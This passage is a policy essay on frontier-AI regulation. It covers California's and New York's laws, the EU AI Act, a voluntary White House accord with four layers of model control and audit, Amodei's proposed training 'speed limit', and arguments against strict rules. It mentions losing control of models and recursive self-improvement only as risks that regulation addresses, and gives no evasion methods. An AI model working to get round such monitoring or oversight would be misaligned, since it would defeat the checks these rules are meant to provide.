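California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It must also send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

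New York's law is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out the ban.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce their large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Felstead sees this as a way to raise safety standards at every company at once. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Developers that sign the voluntary code that accompanies the act agree to define what level of risk is acceptable and not to go ahead if a model exceeds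 it, but Meta refused to sign.

These laws mainly help outsiders see what the companies are doing. A leader who would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe could write a policy that allows it, though publishing it would be embarrassing. The fines are also small compared with the rewards. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion that skipping the tests earned in the example. The power to withdraw a model from sale is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

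American federal rules are weaker still. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary federal review of frontier systems. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked him to publish the review's framework, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. The proposal had not become law by July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

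Then, on September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, sells chips to developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
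- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

In theory, these layers would fill some of the gaps in the developers' own safety policies, including the lack of internal audit. But the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reported.

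None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how much risk it may take, which bears out Gan's criticism. In his model, better safety work alone only partly solves the problem, because companies race harder when the danger falls. If each raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. The model doesn't cover how well audits work, so they might also help.

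### Amodei's speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarizes its five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside testers would test models, with power to block both release and training.
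- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as some already do voluntarily.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The second and fifth parts deal most directly with a leader's appetite for risk, because they replace the leader's own limit on acceptable risk with a public one. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and would let an agency lengthen it substantially.

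Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company says no incident prompted the delay, which it used to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The gap between 14 days and 60 roughly measures how much more caution Amodei would accept if rivals had to match it.

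In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if Anthropic builds six more generations of models before losing control of them, the waits will add 84 days to everyone's lives. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

By the same calculation, the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays companies by no more than a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

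The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Development has also sped up at Anthropic, which was building its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If a generation of models now takes four months instead of eight, a 14-day wait makes up for little of the four lost months, while 60 to 90 days makes up for about half to three-quarters of them.

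The effect of the wait also depends on what counts as a much more capable model. A developer that improved its models by 5% at a time might never trigger the wait, even though its models would be 63% better after ten such steps. Regulators would need to measure progress since the last wait rather than since the last model.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A day later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In September, Sacks had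 suggested that someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

Karpf, who had made a similar complaint in September, cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan, who thinks the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

Some parts of the plan are more open to the charge of regulatory capture than others. Audits and evaluators cost a rich company relatively little and may keep a poorer one out of the market. The waiting period, however, could hurt the leading company most. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does, a rival that was still catching up would not have to wait.

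### The case against strong rules

Some people would die because of a delay. If better AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the threshold is 0.125 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the danger is as large as Amodei or Musk has suggested should find these reductions small, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01% should oppose the delay, because even eliminating that risk would not meet either threshold.

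Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, similarly argues that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI development would probably resume it if the technology was as good as people hoped. Nuclear power gives some reason to doubt this. American regulators authorized no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand also contributed.

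Strong rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. A newcomer must pay for the same audits with far less revenue. In Texas, requiring guarantees from oil producers shifted production toward larger companies. Having fewer AI developers might slow the race, but it would also leave more power with the founders who already have it. California exempts small developers, but this helps them only until they approach the frontier.

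The hardest objection is that an American law cannot slow a laboratory in China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Parekh. Three waits of 60 to 90 days would take up six to nine months, and six would use up the whole lead. Over several generations of models, the plan works only if Chinese developers slow down too or the lead grows. Amodei wants to extend the lead through stricter controls on exports of advanced chips, and also wants to coordinate with China on safety. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but that falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of development.

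American companies would find it harder to escape regulation by moving, because California and the European Union can regulate models sold there, wherever they were trained, and few companies would give up those customers. A limit on how companies use models internally is harder to enforce abroad, because companies do not have to sell those models to anyone.

Regulators can also misjudge the danger, and a government that wants to win a race with China may choose a loose limit. A limit that is too loose would give every company an official excuse to take as much risk as it allows. Adding strict liability or compulsory insurance would give companies a reason to be more careful than the law requires.

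### Which rule offsets which cause

| Rule | Cause of risk-taking it offsets best | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Indifference to strangers' losses | Leaders who underestimate the danger; harm beyond the company's assets; extinction |
| Compulsory insurance | Underestimating the danger; having too few assets to pay for the harm | Risks the insurer can't observe, price or afford; extinction |
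| Suitability test | Selection of dishonest or incompetent leaders | Pressure from rivals; candidates who hide their views; political abuse |
| Published plans, incident reports and audits | Underestimating the danger, or hiding it | Leaders who know the danger and accept it |
| Public cap on risk, with power to block training or release | A high acceptance threshold, whatever its cause | Regulators who misjudge the danger or want to win the race |
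| Common speed limit | Fear of losing ground to rivals | Developers in countries that don't take part |
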